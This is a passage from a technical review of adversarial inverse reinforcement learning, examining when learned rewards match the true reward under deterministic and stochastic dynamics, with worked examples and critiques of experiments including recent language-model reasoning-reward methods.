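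The simplest environment that fails the condition is a cycle in which A leads only to B and B only to A. The expert never has a choice, so its behaviour is consistent with every reward. Adding a clock to the state also removes links, because states at different times can never be successors of the same state. Each time step then has its own constant, so g can contain an arbitrary time-dependent bonus. The bonus doesn't affect behaviour when all episodes have the same length, but it could make an agent finish early or late if the agent could choose when to finish.

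Kang distinguishes linking from another requirement, that every state have a transition into it. If a state, such as a starting position to which the agent never returns, has no transition into it, h is unconstrained at that state, and any error in h passes into g there. Full decomposability excludes such states, but many practical tasks contain them.

It is often hard to tell whether an environment satisfies the condition. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments do. Gleave and Toyer write that they could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks such as Atari games and tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Kang expects deterministic systems with little branching to fail it routinely.

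### If the match is inexact

The theorem requires an exact match on every transition, but its proof also gives a rough bound for approximate matches. If the score is wrong by at most ε on each transition, the errors in h at two states linked in one step can differ by up to 2ε/γ. Over a chain of n links, the difference can grow to 2nε/γ. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and a chain of 20 links, it can reach 2.2, which is more than the whole reward in the examples above. This is the worst case, and errors of opposite sign will partly cancel, but a large environment joined by long chains still needs a much more accurate discriminator than a small one.

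The links must also appear in the data. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so in principle it eventually tries them all. If the reward for A were 20 instead of 1 in the two-state example, the log-odds in favour of A would be 10, and the expert would choose B about once in 22,000 steps. A demonstration of a thousand steps would probably contain no such choice. The analyst could infer that A was better than B, but estimating the size of the gap would require estimating a very small probability. An expert with strong preferences can therefore leave the environment disconnected in the data even though the environment itself satisfies the condition.

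### Text generation

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), uses the same description and adds that the reward is missing and has to come from data.

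The transitions are deterministic, as the theorem requires. But each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts can be alternatives only if they are identical except for their last token. Chains of alternatives therefore connect no other texts, and the states fall into separate groups, one for each unfinished text.

To see what this does to g, let c(p) be the error in h shared by all one-token continuations of a text p. The equation from the proof becomes

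g(s) = r(s) + c(p) − γc(s),

where p is the text s without its last token. The function c is arbitrary, so for any values of g on unfinished texts one can find a c that produces them, working forward from the prompt. Only the rewards of finished texts then have to adjust. The demonstrations thus place no constraint at all on the reward of an intermediate step.

Suppose a solution consists of one reasoning step, sound or flawed, followed by a right or wrong answer. One reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a flawed step and 0 otherwise. A second reward gives 0 for either step and 1 for a right answer, but subtracts 1 from the reward for any answer that follows a flawed step. Both rewards depend only on the state, because the state is the text so far, which includes the step. Without discounting, both also produce the same expert, which writes the sound step 73% of the time and, after either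 step, gives the right answer 73% of the time.

The total reward over a finished text is better determined. With γ = 1, the errors cancel along the sequence, and the sum of g equals the sum of r plus a constant for each prompt. We can therefore use the sum of g to compare two complete answers to the same prompt, but the comparison adds no information beyond the expert's log-probabilities for them.

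There is an exception when the expert can stop after any token, finished texts earn nothing further, and the analyst fixes h at zero for all of them. Stopping then has a known future value and is an alternative to every continuation, so the error in h is zero throughout, and g equals r everywhere except possibly at the prompt. However, these conditions rule out a reward for the finished answer itself, whose correctness is usually what matters most.

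Some of the links would return if states didn't record their full history. For example, two sequences of chess moves can lead to the same position, which then has more than one predecessor. A neural network also gives similar texts similar rewards, so in practice training will produce one of the many possible solutions. Which one depends on the network and how it is trained, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that solution to be the true reward.

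### Rewards from reasoning traces

Several groups have recently trained rewards from examples of language-model output. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on demonstrations with ordinary supervised learning, then use the identity between log-probability and advantage to write the resulting log-probability of a token as r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s). They describe the reward as unique only up to potential shaping, which is correct for this setting. The reward they use for a token is its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through the fine-tuning. In one example, a solution multiplies 5 hours of overtime by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit gets a low score. Further training on this reward improved on the supervised model for four base models and four instruction-following benchmarks. Appending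 a token always has the same effect, so the environment doesn't change between the two stages, and the ambiguity that makes advantages dangerous under new dynamics does little harm here.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to AIRL's discriminator. The state is a question with the reasoning steps so far, and the action is the next step. The discriminator has the form exp f/(exp f + π), but f is an unrestricted network with no separate g and h, so at best it converges to the advantage. The positive examples are correct solutions generated by the model itself, so even a perfect f would reflect the model's own tendencies as well as correctness. The policy also receives a separate reward for correct final answers. Training with both signals raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5.

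Jin and colleagues also use the learned reward to choose among candidate solutions, which raises two problems. They define this reward as log D − log(1 − D), or f − log π, which is zero for every step at the matched optimum. It can therefore help rank solutions only if training stops short of that optimum. They also score each solution by its lowest step reward. Shaping leaves the total reward almost unchanged but can change which step has the lowest reward, so the ranking depends on the part of the reward that demonstrations don't determine.

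Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, depart further from the original AIRL, though they call their method R-AIRL. Their classifier scores individual tokens, and its formula omits the policy's probability. They argue that training it to separate expert text from model text would mostly teach it to recognise style, so they count the model's own traces as positive examples if the final answer agrees with the expert's. The negative examples are traces that disagree and expert traces with errors added. The classifier's log-odds measure how typical a token is of the positive examples. They don't equal the expert's log-probability, so the theorem does not apply.

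The scores are still useful. With the best of three reward spacings for each case, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Rewarding every token was risky. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, one model solved 38.4% of problems with dense rewards and 85.8% with a single score at the end of the trace. The classifier could also locate an error that the researchers had planted in a correct solution. For the best model, the largest drop in reward came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. Part of this success may come from having seen similar errors, since the training set included deliberately corrupted traces. The result is evidence that the classifier can detect mistakes, but it doesn't show that the classifier recovers the reward behind the expert's choices.

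*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of dividing reward between steps. A second language model, the judge, is given only the question and the final answer. It estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set, and that estimate is the policy's reward. The whole answer is in effect one action, with no later state whose value could be confused with the reward. On tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers, the method matched training with an exact correctness check. But the judge is still a GAIL-style classifier, so if the policy's answers became indistinguishable from the references, it would assign every answer a probability of 1/2.

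| Work | What receives a score | Policy's probability in the discriminator | Separate g and h | Learned reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Reasoning step | Yes | No | log D − log(1 − D) |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Token | No | No | log D − log(1 − D) |
| Bou and colleagues | Final answer | No | No | D |

The 2017 guarantee therefore does not apply to any of the three systems. Adding a state-only g and a shaping term would not be enough, because the links between texts would still be missing.

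### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

Theorem C.1 shows that a state-only g can be sufficient. Conversely, Fu and colleagues claim in Theorem 5.2 that a reward r'(s,a,s') must depend only on the state if it is disentangled for all dynamics. Their proof is the three-state example in which swapping two actions sends an agent with a shaped reward through the wrong state.

That example supports a narrower result, because its true reward depends only on the state and its shaped reward only on the state and action. Both restrictions are needed. A true reward that depends on the action is trivially disentangled with respect to itself but isn't state-only. If r' may depend on the next state, it can be r'(s,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). This shaping preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics, so r' is disentangled but not state-only.

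Under both restrictions, the result has a short proof. Under dynamics where all the actions available in a state lead to the same next state, a soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward is indifferent between the actions and chooses uniformly. A reward r'(s,a) that was higher for one action would make the agent prefer that action. A reward that gives the same policy as the state-only reward under all dynamics, including these, therefore cannot depend on the action.

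If r' may also depend on the next state, the same argument still shows that it cannot depend on the action. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and there are enough actions to move from any state directly to any other. If r and r' produce the same policy, their soft advantages are equal, and rearranging gives r' − r = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their value functions. A reward that transfers to all dynamics is therefore the true state-only reward plus, at most, a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state the agent actually reaches.

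AIRL's complete score is g plus shaping by h, so under any dynamics it leads to the same policy as g alone, as long as one evaluates h at the state the agent actually reaches and, in tasks that end, sets it to zero at the end. Discarding h after training is therefore convenient but not necessary. Keeping it does damage only when someone stores the score as a function of state and action.

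## Experiments on recovered rewards, from 2017 onward

Researchers have tested AIRL in three ways. Imitation tests measure whether the policy trained alongside the discriminator performs well in the original environment. Good performance there requires only a good total score f. Recovery tests compare the learned reward with the true one. Transfer tests train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward after the environment has changed. Doing well on one test does not imply doing well on the others.

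### The original tests

Fu and colleagues tested reward recovery on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. Any action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and the agent always began in state 1. The problems were small enough to store g and h as tables and compute the policy with soft value iteration, so neither network error nor imperfect reinforcement learning could affect the result. The state-only g matched the true reward once the two had the same mean. A g that could also depend on the action became a shaped advantage. When the researchers changed the transition matrix, the state-only reward still led to optimal performance, while the action-dependent one did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

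This is the paper's most direct evidence of recovery, but it may not be evidence for Theorem C.1. Fu and colleagues do not say whether each action led to a single next state. A randomly drawn matrix would normally contain probabilities between 0 and 1. If theirs did, the theorem doesn't cover these problems and the match needs another explanation. The comparison is also a visual one, between shaded squares, with no figure for the error. (*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later applied random matrix theory to the transfer question.)

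The two larger experiments tested transfer. In the first, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go round a wall on the left, and in the test it had to go round on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The scores are average true rewards over five runs:

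| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only g | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, action-dependent g | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory discriminator, action-dependent | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the action-dependent reward, the agent took its old path, which the wall now blocked. The ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. A reward that only encoded the old movements could not have produced this gait. But the ant scored only 41% of what training on the true reward achieved, and that score could mean either that g was wrong or that it was just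 hard to optimise.

In the continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues made g a linear function and h a neural network. A linear g has little capacity to absorb unwanted shaping, so this restriction may explain some of the success that would otherwise be attributed to the theorem.

They also ran imitation tests with 50 demonstrations per task. AIRL with an action-dependent g did about as well as GAIL. Restricting g to the state lowered the score only slightly on three of the four tasks, but on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the score fell from 1,840 to 892, while the expert scored 1,811. Under the theorem's assumptions, the restriction should not lower the score, because h can supply everything that varies with the action. At least one assumption must therefore have failed on the half-cheetah. The true reward may have depended on more than the state, the linear g may have been too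 simple, or training may have stopped far from the matched optimum.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

Judging a reward by training an agent on it can mislead, because a correct reward scores low if the training algorithm fails, and a wrong reward scores high if its errors are confined to states the agent never needs to visit. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares reward functions directly.

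EPIC first removes any potential shaping from each reward R by computing

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are independent random draws from fixed distributions of states and actions. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R leaves C(R) unchanged. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

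For a state-only reward r, the formula simplifies to γ(r(s') − E[r(S)]). The distance between two such rewards then depends only on how well they correlate across states. If the distance is zero, one reward equals the other up to an added constant and a positive factor, at least on the states included, which is nearly the conclusion of Theorem C.1. EPIC treats s' as a separate input, so if an action-dependent g contains the term γΦ(T(s,a)) from the old transitions, EPIC doesn't remove that term as shaping.

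Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to the maze from the AIRL paper. They measured distances over transitions from a random policy, from an expert and from a mixture of the two, and then trained new agents on each learned reward, with nine runs per reward:

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside it | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
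| True reward | about 0 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03–0.04 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06–0.10 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only g | 0.40–0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent g | 0.78–0.93 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The state-only distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of between about 0.35 and 0.67. The reward AIRL recovered was therefore related to the true reward, but far from equal to it up to a constant. The action-dependent reward was negatively correlated with the true reward on all three sets of transitions.

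Both AIRL imitators performed almost perfectly in the original maze, yet new agents trained on their rewards failed there too, so the change of walls cannot be the cause. The training algorithm alone cannot be the cause either, since new agents succeeded with the rewards learned from labels and preferences. Those two methods had more direct information about the true reward than AIRL did, so the table does not compare the methods on equal terms. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable on the transitions their own policies took and wrong on those a new agent takes early in training.

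In 2017, by contrast, Fu and colleagues' state-only reward had come within 0.4 points of the true one on the same maze task. The theorem's assumptions about the environment and the reward class were the same both times, so the difference must come from training.

EPIC can also miss errors in a reward when the transitions it is computed on rarely reach them, as Gleave and colleagues showed with a reward they called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward except near a false goal, which has a higher reward than the real one. Random and expert policies rarely or never go there, and Mirage's distance from the true reward was below 0.02 on their transitions. The distance was 0.40 on the mixture, about the same as for state-only AIRL, and agents trained on Mirage failed in both mazes.

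### One ant, three papers

Two later methods also learn state-only rewards and were tested on the disabled ant. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, adjust the reward until a soft-optimal agent visits states as often as the expert does. This needs only one reward network and no shaping term. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, alternate between improving the policy slightly and adjusting the reward slightly to make the demonstrations more probable. They prove that the reward's parameters approach a stationary point of the likelihood, but this doesn't imply that the learned reward is the true one.

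| Reward learned on the intact ant | Score reported by Ni and colleagues | Score reported by Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 130.3 | 130.3 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 145.5 | – |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | 156.45 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | – | 187.69 |
| True reward | 315.5 | 320.15 |

Fu and colleagues' original score for AIRL was also 130.3. Three independent experiments are unlikely to agree to one decimal place, so both later papers presumably copied the number. Ni and colleagues' score of 315.5 for the true reward also matches the 2017 figure. Their GAIL score of −29.9 is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze; for the ant, Fu and colleagues reported −58.8.

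The table therefore probably contains only one AIRL experiment. Fu and colleagues ran it with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that collects new experience for every update. The later papers used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and maximises reward plus entropy. A difference in scores could come from either the reward or the algorithm. f-IRL's score differs by 15 points between the two papers, more than its 11-point lead over AIRL in the first. Zeng and colleagues' lead of 57 points is harder to dismiss, though their reward achieved only 59% of what the true reward did.

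Zeng and colleagues ran AIRL themselves in a different test, training directly on the disabled ant with demonstrations from the intact one. AIRL scored −5.39, f-IRL 188.85 and their own method 221.51. This is a fair test of usefulness, but the theorem doesn't cover it. If the disabled ant cannot reproduce the intact ant's movements, the discriminator can always distinguish the two ants' movements, and there is no optimum where the two match.

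AIRL also did poorly at imitation when Ni and colleagues reimplemented it with SAC and gave it 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories. Despite what they call "tremendous tuning", it reached 19% of the expert's return on the half-cheetah and at most 1% on three other robots, whereas f-IRL usually reached between 80% and 97%. When they trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards in the original environment, the half-cheetah trained on AIRL's reward scored −3% of the expert's return, compared with 102% for f-IRL and 96% for maximum-entropy IRL. They did not try AIRL's other rewards, because the imitators had done so poorly. Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their imitation results after failing to tune it. None of these runs came near the matched optimum, so they show how hard it can be to reach but not what g would be there.

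### Rewards that fit only the latest policy

Suppose the imitator used to wander into a corner of the maze but no longer does. Neither the expert's data nor the imitator's now includes that corner, so training no longer keeps g at its earlier low value there. This doesn't affect the imitator, but a new agent, which starts by moving at random, soon reaches the corner and receives whatever value the network now produces. Gleave and colleagues' maze showed this pattern, with a good imitator but a reward that could not train a second agent.

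Fu and colleagues' pool of samples from the previous 20 iterations keeps abandoned states in the data a little longer. But the formula for D still contains only the latest policy π, which introduces an error. Let d_mix and π_mix be the state frequencies and action probabilities in the pool. Solving for the best f as before gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_mix(s)) + log(π(a|s)/π_mix(a|s)).

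The last term is new. If the latest policy takes an action half the time and the pool contains it a quarter of the time, f is too high by log 2 ≈ 0.69. The error disappears once the last 20 policies are the same, but by then the pool no longer contains the early mistakes either.

Ni and colleagues find a similar error in AIRL's link to maximum likelihood. The weights AIRL gives to samples are correct only when the policy already equals the expert's and the discriminator is optimal.

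### Rewards after the end of an episode

Many tasks end early, for example when a robot falls over. Standard implementations give the agent no reward after that, which amounts to fixing the terminal state's reward at zero instead of learning it. The theorem gives g = r + (1 − γ)c and h = V* + c, where c can be any constant, so it doesn't determine whether zero is high or low relative to g.

Suppose h at the terminal state is learned like any other value, γ is 0.99 and c is 10. Then g includes an extra 0.1 on every step before the end and nothing after it. An agent that could finish now would gain about 6.3 by wandering for another 100 steps instead. If c were −10, it would gain by finishing as soon as possible. In the original environment, the error would not show in the complete score f, because the shaping term cancels it, but an agent trained on g alone would act on it.

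One fix is to set h to zero in terminal states, which forces c to be zero. Another is to treat the end as a state the agent enters and never leaves, and to learn its reward too. That state then also adds (1 − γ)c to the reward at every step, so the discounted total of this bonus is c no matter when the episode ends. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues used the second fix in their 2019 algorithm, discriminator-actor-critic.

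Leaving the reward after an episode ends at zero, instead of learning it, can also spoil the imitator's training. The imitator's reward, log D − log(1 − D), is negative whenever D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, is below one half. Early in training, most steps have a negative reward, so a robot may learn to fall over at once because that ends the episode and stops the losses. In Ni and colleagues' tests, AIRL scored close to zero on the hopper, walker and ant tasks, whose standard versions end when the robot falls. It did a little better on the half-cheetah task, which doesn't end that way. Ni and colleagues didn't test whether early endings caused the low scores, and other failures could produce the same scores.

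### The choice of policy optimiser

AIRL allows any method for improving the policy. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that using SAC for this makes AIRL better at imitation but worse at recovering a transferable reward.

In Zhang and colleagues' imitation tests on four simulated robots, AIRL with SAC came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than AIRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method related to TRPO. This contradicts the near-zero scores that Ni and colleagues got with SAC, at least on the three robots that both groups used. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used a buffer of a million expert steps and Ni and colleagues had at most 16 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues also updated the policy several times for each discriminator update to keep the discriminator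 from overfitting.

Their case against SAC as a way to recover rewards begins with a theorem. The expert maximises reward alone, and the learner maximises reward plus α times entropy. If the two Q-functions differ only by some function Φ(s), the learned reward is

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π*(a'|s')].

The last term depends on how the expert behaves in the next state, and therefore on the old dynamics. But it arises only because the theorem assumes different objectives for the expert and the learner. Fu and colleagues' expert also maximises entropy, so the same term appears on both sides and cancels. The assumptions also conflict, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability and a strict maximiser never takes an inferior action. A single policy can be both only if all actions are equally good.

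The imitator's training signal gives a better reason for concern. It equals f − log π, which already contains an entropy bonus with weight 1. When Zhang and colleagues pass this signal to SAC, SAC adds its own bonus with weight α, bringing the total weight to 1 + α. At the matched optimum the signal is zero everywhere, so the extra bonus pushes the policy towards choosing uniformly. In a one-off choice with f = log π_E and α = 1, the best policy chooses actions in proportion to the square root of π_E. If the expert takes an action 73% of the time, this policy takes it only 62% of the time. The policy can't stay at π_E, so the theorem's fifth assumption fails. PPO without an added entropy bonus counts entropy only once, as AIRL's derivation requires.

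Zhang and colleagues propose a hybrid that learns the reward with PPO in the original environment, then uses SAC to train the new agent in the changed one. As written, their procedure gives the new agent the whole signal log D − log(1 − D) rather than g alone. Like Jin and colleagues' step reward, this signal is informative only if training stops before reaching the matched optimum. The experiments therefore test whether the discriminator's output transfers, not whether g equals the true reward.

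The five transfer tests had five runs each. Three moved rewards between mazes, one repeated the disabled-ant test, and one doubled the length of the ant's legs. In the paper's charts, the hybrid came close to training on the true reward in all five tests, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever optimiser trained the new agent. Using PPO for both stages also did well when a single wall moved, but fell behind the hybrid on the harder tests.

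The researchers also checked whether their results depended on when they stopped training. In one maze and on the ant, they saved the reward at six points during the last million steps, and all six versions transferred well. The ant's reward was still changing after 4 million steps, and they considered it fully learned only after 9 million.

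## Why recovery fails when transitions are random

The 2017 theorem assumes that each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. In many real tasks, the same action can lead to different next states because wheels slip or other drivers react. This causes two problems for the theorem's argument. First, AIRL's score usually cannot equal the soft advantage, so training has no matched optimum to reach. Second, even a score that equals the advantage on average can contain the wrong reward. Kang separates the two problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

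### A score that depends on chance

The soft advantage A*(s,a) depends only on the state and action, but AIRL's score, f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), depends on the next state s'. The two can be equal only if h has the same value at every state the action might lead to. Gleave and Toyer also point out that if two actions in s can both lead to s', that transition gets the same score under either action, although their advantages may differ. In most random environments, therefore, no choice of g and h makes f equal A*. This is a failure of realizability, so a bigger network for g or h would not help.

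Fu and colleagues addressed this difficulty in one sentence, saying that in stochastic environments f(s,a,s') can be viewed as a single-sample estimate of A*(s,a). This defence works only if training finds the true functions, g = r and h = V*, for which the average of f over next states is exactly A*. The two-state example from the deterministic case shows that training may not find them.

In that example the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, γ = 0.5, and the agent can choose "go to A" or "go to B" in either state. Suppose now that a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise puts the agent in the other state. The agent still has the same options in both states, so V*(A) is still 1 higher than V*(B). Choosing "go to A" instead of "go to B" raises the chance of landing in A from 20% to 80%, which raises the expected value of the next state by 0.6 × 1, or 0.3 after discounting. The expert's log-odds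 for "go to A" are therefore 0.3, so it chooses that action 57.4% of the time. The soft advantages are −0.554 for "go to A" and −0.854 for "go to B".

Solving the soft Bellman equations gives V*(A) ≈ 2.909 and V*(B) ≈ 1.909. With the true g and h, the score is −0.454 whenever the agent arrives in A and −0.954 whenever it arrives in B, wherever it started. The weighted average of these scores, 0.8 × (−0.454) + 0.2 × (−0.954) = −0.554, is correct.

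If the imitator's policy is held fixed at the expert's, both produce the same distribution of transitions, and the ideal discriminator would output 1/2 for every transition. The loss on each transition is lowest when f equals log π_E(a|s), which is A*, and the slope of this loss with respect to f is proportional to 2D − 1. Since f can have only one value for all arrivals in A, the total loss is lowest when D averages 1/2 over those arrivals.

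The expert arrives in A after choosing "go to A" 84.4% of the time and after a failed "go to B" 15.6% of the time. The best score is very close to the average advantage in those proportions:

0.844 × (−0.554) + 0.156 × (−0.854) ≈ −0.601.

For arrivals in B, the proportions are 25.2% and 74.8%, and the best score is about −0.779.

| Action | Lands in | Share of expert steps | A* | f from the true g and h | Best-fitting f |
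|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | A | 46% | −0.554 | −0.454 | −0.601 |
| Go to A | B | 11% | −0.554 | −0.954 | −0.779 |
| Go to B | A | 9% | −0.854 | −0.454 | −0.601 |
| Go to B | B | 34% | −0.854 | −0.954 | −0.779 |

Landing in A scores 0.178 higher than landing in B. In AIRL's formula that difference is 0.5(h(A) − h(B)), so h is 0.356 higher in A. The score for a given arrival is the same from either starting state, so g(A) − g(B) = h(A) − h(B). The learned reward gap is therefore about 0.356, while the true gap is 1. (Fitting f to A* by least squares instead gives 0.355.) The calculation uses exact probabilities, so more demonstrations would not change the result.

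The policy then trains on this score. Because f does not depend on the starting state here, the agent's prospects are the same from A and from B, and only the next arrival matters. "Go to A" raises the probability of arriving in A by 0.6, so the best response chooses it with log-odds of 0.6 × 0.178 ≈ 0.107, compared with the expert's 0.3. The expert's policy is therefore not a fixed point of training, because an imitator that already matched it would go from choosing "Go to A" 57.4% of the time to choosing it 52.7% of the time.

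Once the imitator changes, the discriminator changes too, partly because the imitator now visits A less often than the expert does. The two can come to rest at a different point, where each is optimal against the other. Solving approximately for that point gives a reward gap of about 0.46 and an imitator that chooses A about 53% of the time. If training settled there, the imitation would be stable but mediocre, and the recovered reward gap would be less than half the true one.

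### Why an unbiased estimate is not enough

Recovery fails because the discriminator's best score averages over the actions that might have led to a given next state, whereas the Bellman equation averages over the next states that a given action might produce. In a deterministic environment where different actions lead to different states, the next state identifies the action, so the two averages agree. When actions can slip, arriving in A is weaker evidence that the agent tried to reach A, and the fitted scores for A and B move closer together.

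Kang proves a related result about another common way of fitting values, which minimises the squared Bellman error computed from a single sampled next state. The expected value of this loss is the intended squared error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. The extra term depends on the function being fitted, so minimising the total favours functions that vary too little. The same happens with the discriminator because, when D is close to 1/2, its loss exceeds the minimum by about a quarter of the squared difference between f and log π. In the slip example, the variance term for the true functions is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, so their excess loss is about 0.010, while the best-fitting functions have an excess loss of only 0.0035. Training therefore favours the wrong reward, even though the right one gives unbiased estimates.

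How much this matters depends on how often moves fail. Repeating the calculation with other success rates, still with the policy held at the expert's, gives:

| Moves succeed | Expert's log-odds for A | Learned reward gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AIRL's decomposition as approximate under stochastic dynamics. That description is fair at a 1% failure rate, but at 40% the learned reward has almost disappeared. In this symmetrical example, the learned reward still keeps the right order, so a planner that ignores entropy would still head for A. With several states, some noisier to reach than others, the gaps would shrink by different amounts and the order might not be preserved.

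Letting g depend on the action restores realizability, but g then no longer recovers the reward. Setting g(s,a) = A*(s,a) and h = 0 makes the score equal the advantage exactly. In the deterministic case, an action-dependent g left h completely free. Here "go to A" can lead to either state, so an exact match requires h(A) = h(B), and g must then be the soft advantage plus a constant. Of the solutions the deterministic case allowed, this one transfers worst.

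This is relevant to the small 2017 experiment in which AIRL recovered the reward in problems with randomly drawn transition matrices. If every action in those problems could lead to many of the 16 states, it would be hard to infer the action from the next state, and the state-only g should have come out much too flat. The good match that Fu and colleagues report would be easier to explain if each action had a single outcome, or if their code for these problems used the expected value of h at the next state.

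### When several rewards fit on average

Suppose someone repairs the score so that it only has to equal the advantage on average over next states. (Later methods do this by replacing h(s') with its expected value.) Kang shows what is then left to prove. With a state-only reward, the condition is

g(s) + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s) = r(s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a] − V*(s).

As in the deterministic proof, let Δ = h − V* and δ = g − r. Rearranging gives

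δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a] for every action a.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. For γ above zero, the expected value of Δ at the next state must be the same under all actions available in s. A constant Δ always satisfies this. The completeness condition is that no other function of state satisfies it in every state. If that condition holds, then Δ = c and g = r + (1 − γ)c, as before. If a non-constant function also satisfies it, adding the corresponding δ to the true reward gives another state-only reward with the same soft-optimal policy.

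The slip example meets the condition because the expected values of Δ under the two actions differ by 0.6(Δ(A) − Δ(B)), which is zero only if Δ is constant. An analyst who knew the success rate could divide the expert's log-odds of 0.3 by 0.5 × 0.6 and obtain the true reward gap of 1. So the demonstrations contain the necessary information, and AIRL's error there comes entirely from the form of its score.

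The reverse can also happen. Suppose an environment has three states, with the same two actions available in each. Action a always leads to state 2, and action b leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward in state 1 and subtracting 1 from the reward in state 3 doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An agent that chooses b gains 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, so b is as attractive as before, and so is a. In the notation above, Δ = (1, 0, −1) has an expected next-state value of zero under both actions, so δ = (1, 0, −1). Yet every pair of states is linked, because the agent can reach all three states in one step from any state.

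Unlike in the slip example, AIRL's unrepaired score can match the advantage perfectly in this environment. Let γ = 0.5 and let the true rewards in states 1, 2 and 3 be 3, 1 and −3. Expected future rewards are the same from every state, so the values differ by the same amounts as the rewards. Action a leads to a reward of 1 and action b to an average reward of 0, so after discounting, the expert's log-odds for a are 0.5, and it chooses a 62% of the time. For the score to equal log π_E(b|s) after both outcomes of b, h must be the same in states 1 and 3, and to match the log-odds, h(2) must be 1 higher. Solving for g then gives rewards of 0, 1 and 0 in states 1, 2 and 3, up to a constant.

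With these functions, the discriminator outputs 1/2 on every transition and the imitator copies the expert exactly, so training would show no sign of a problem. But the learned reward g is the same for the best and worst states. If a new environment made b lead to state 1 every time, an agent trained on the true reward would choose a only 27% of the time, while one trained on g would still choose it 62% of the time.

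In a finite environment, one can check completeness with linear algebra. In each state, subtracting one action's next-state probabilities from another's gives a vector. Completeness holds if the vectors from all n states together span n − 1 dimensions. In the three-state example, every state gives the same vector, (−½, 1, −½), so the vectors span one dimension instead of the required two. In a deterministic environment, each vector has a 1 for one next state and a −1 for another, so it represents a link between those states. The vectors span n − 1 dimensions exactly when the links connect all the states, so completeness reduces to the decomposability condition.

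When transitions are random, completeness is a stronger requirement than having all states linked. If the states fall into unlinked groups, a function that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere has the same expected value under all actions, so completeness fails. But completeness can also fail when all the states are linked, as in the three-state example.

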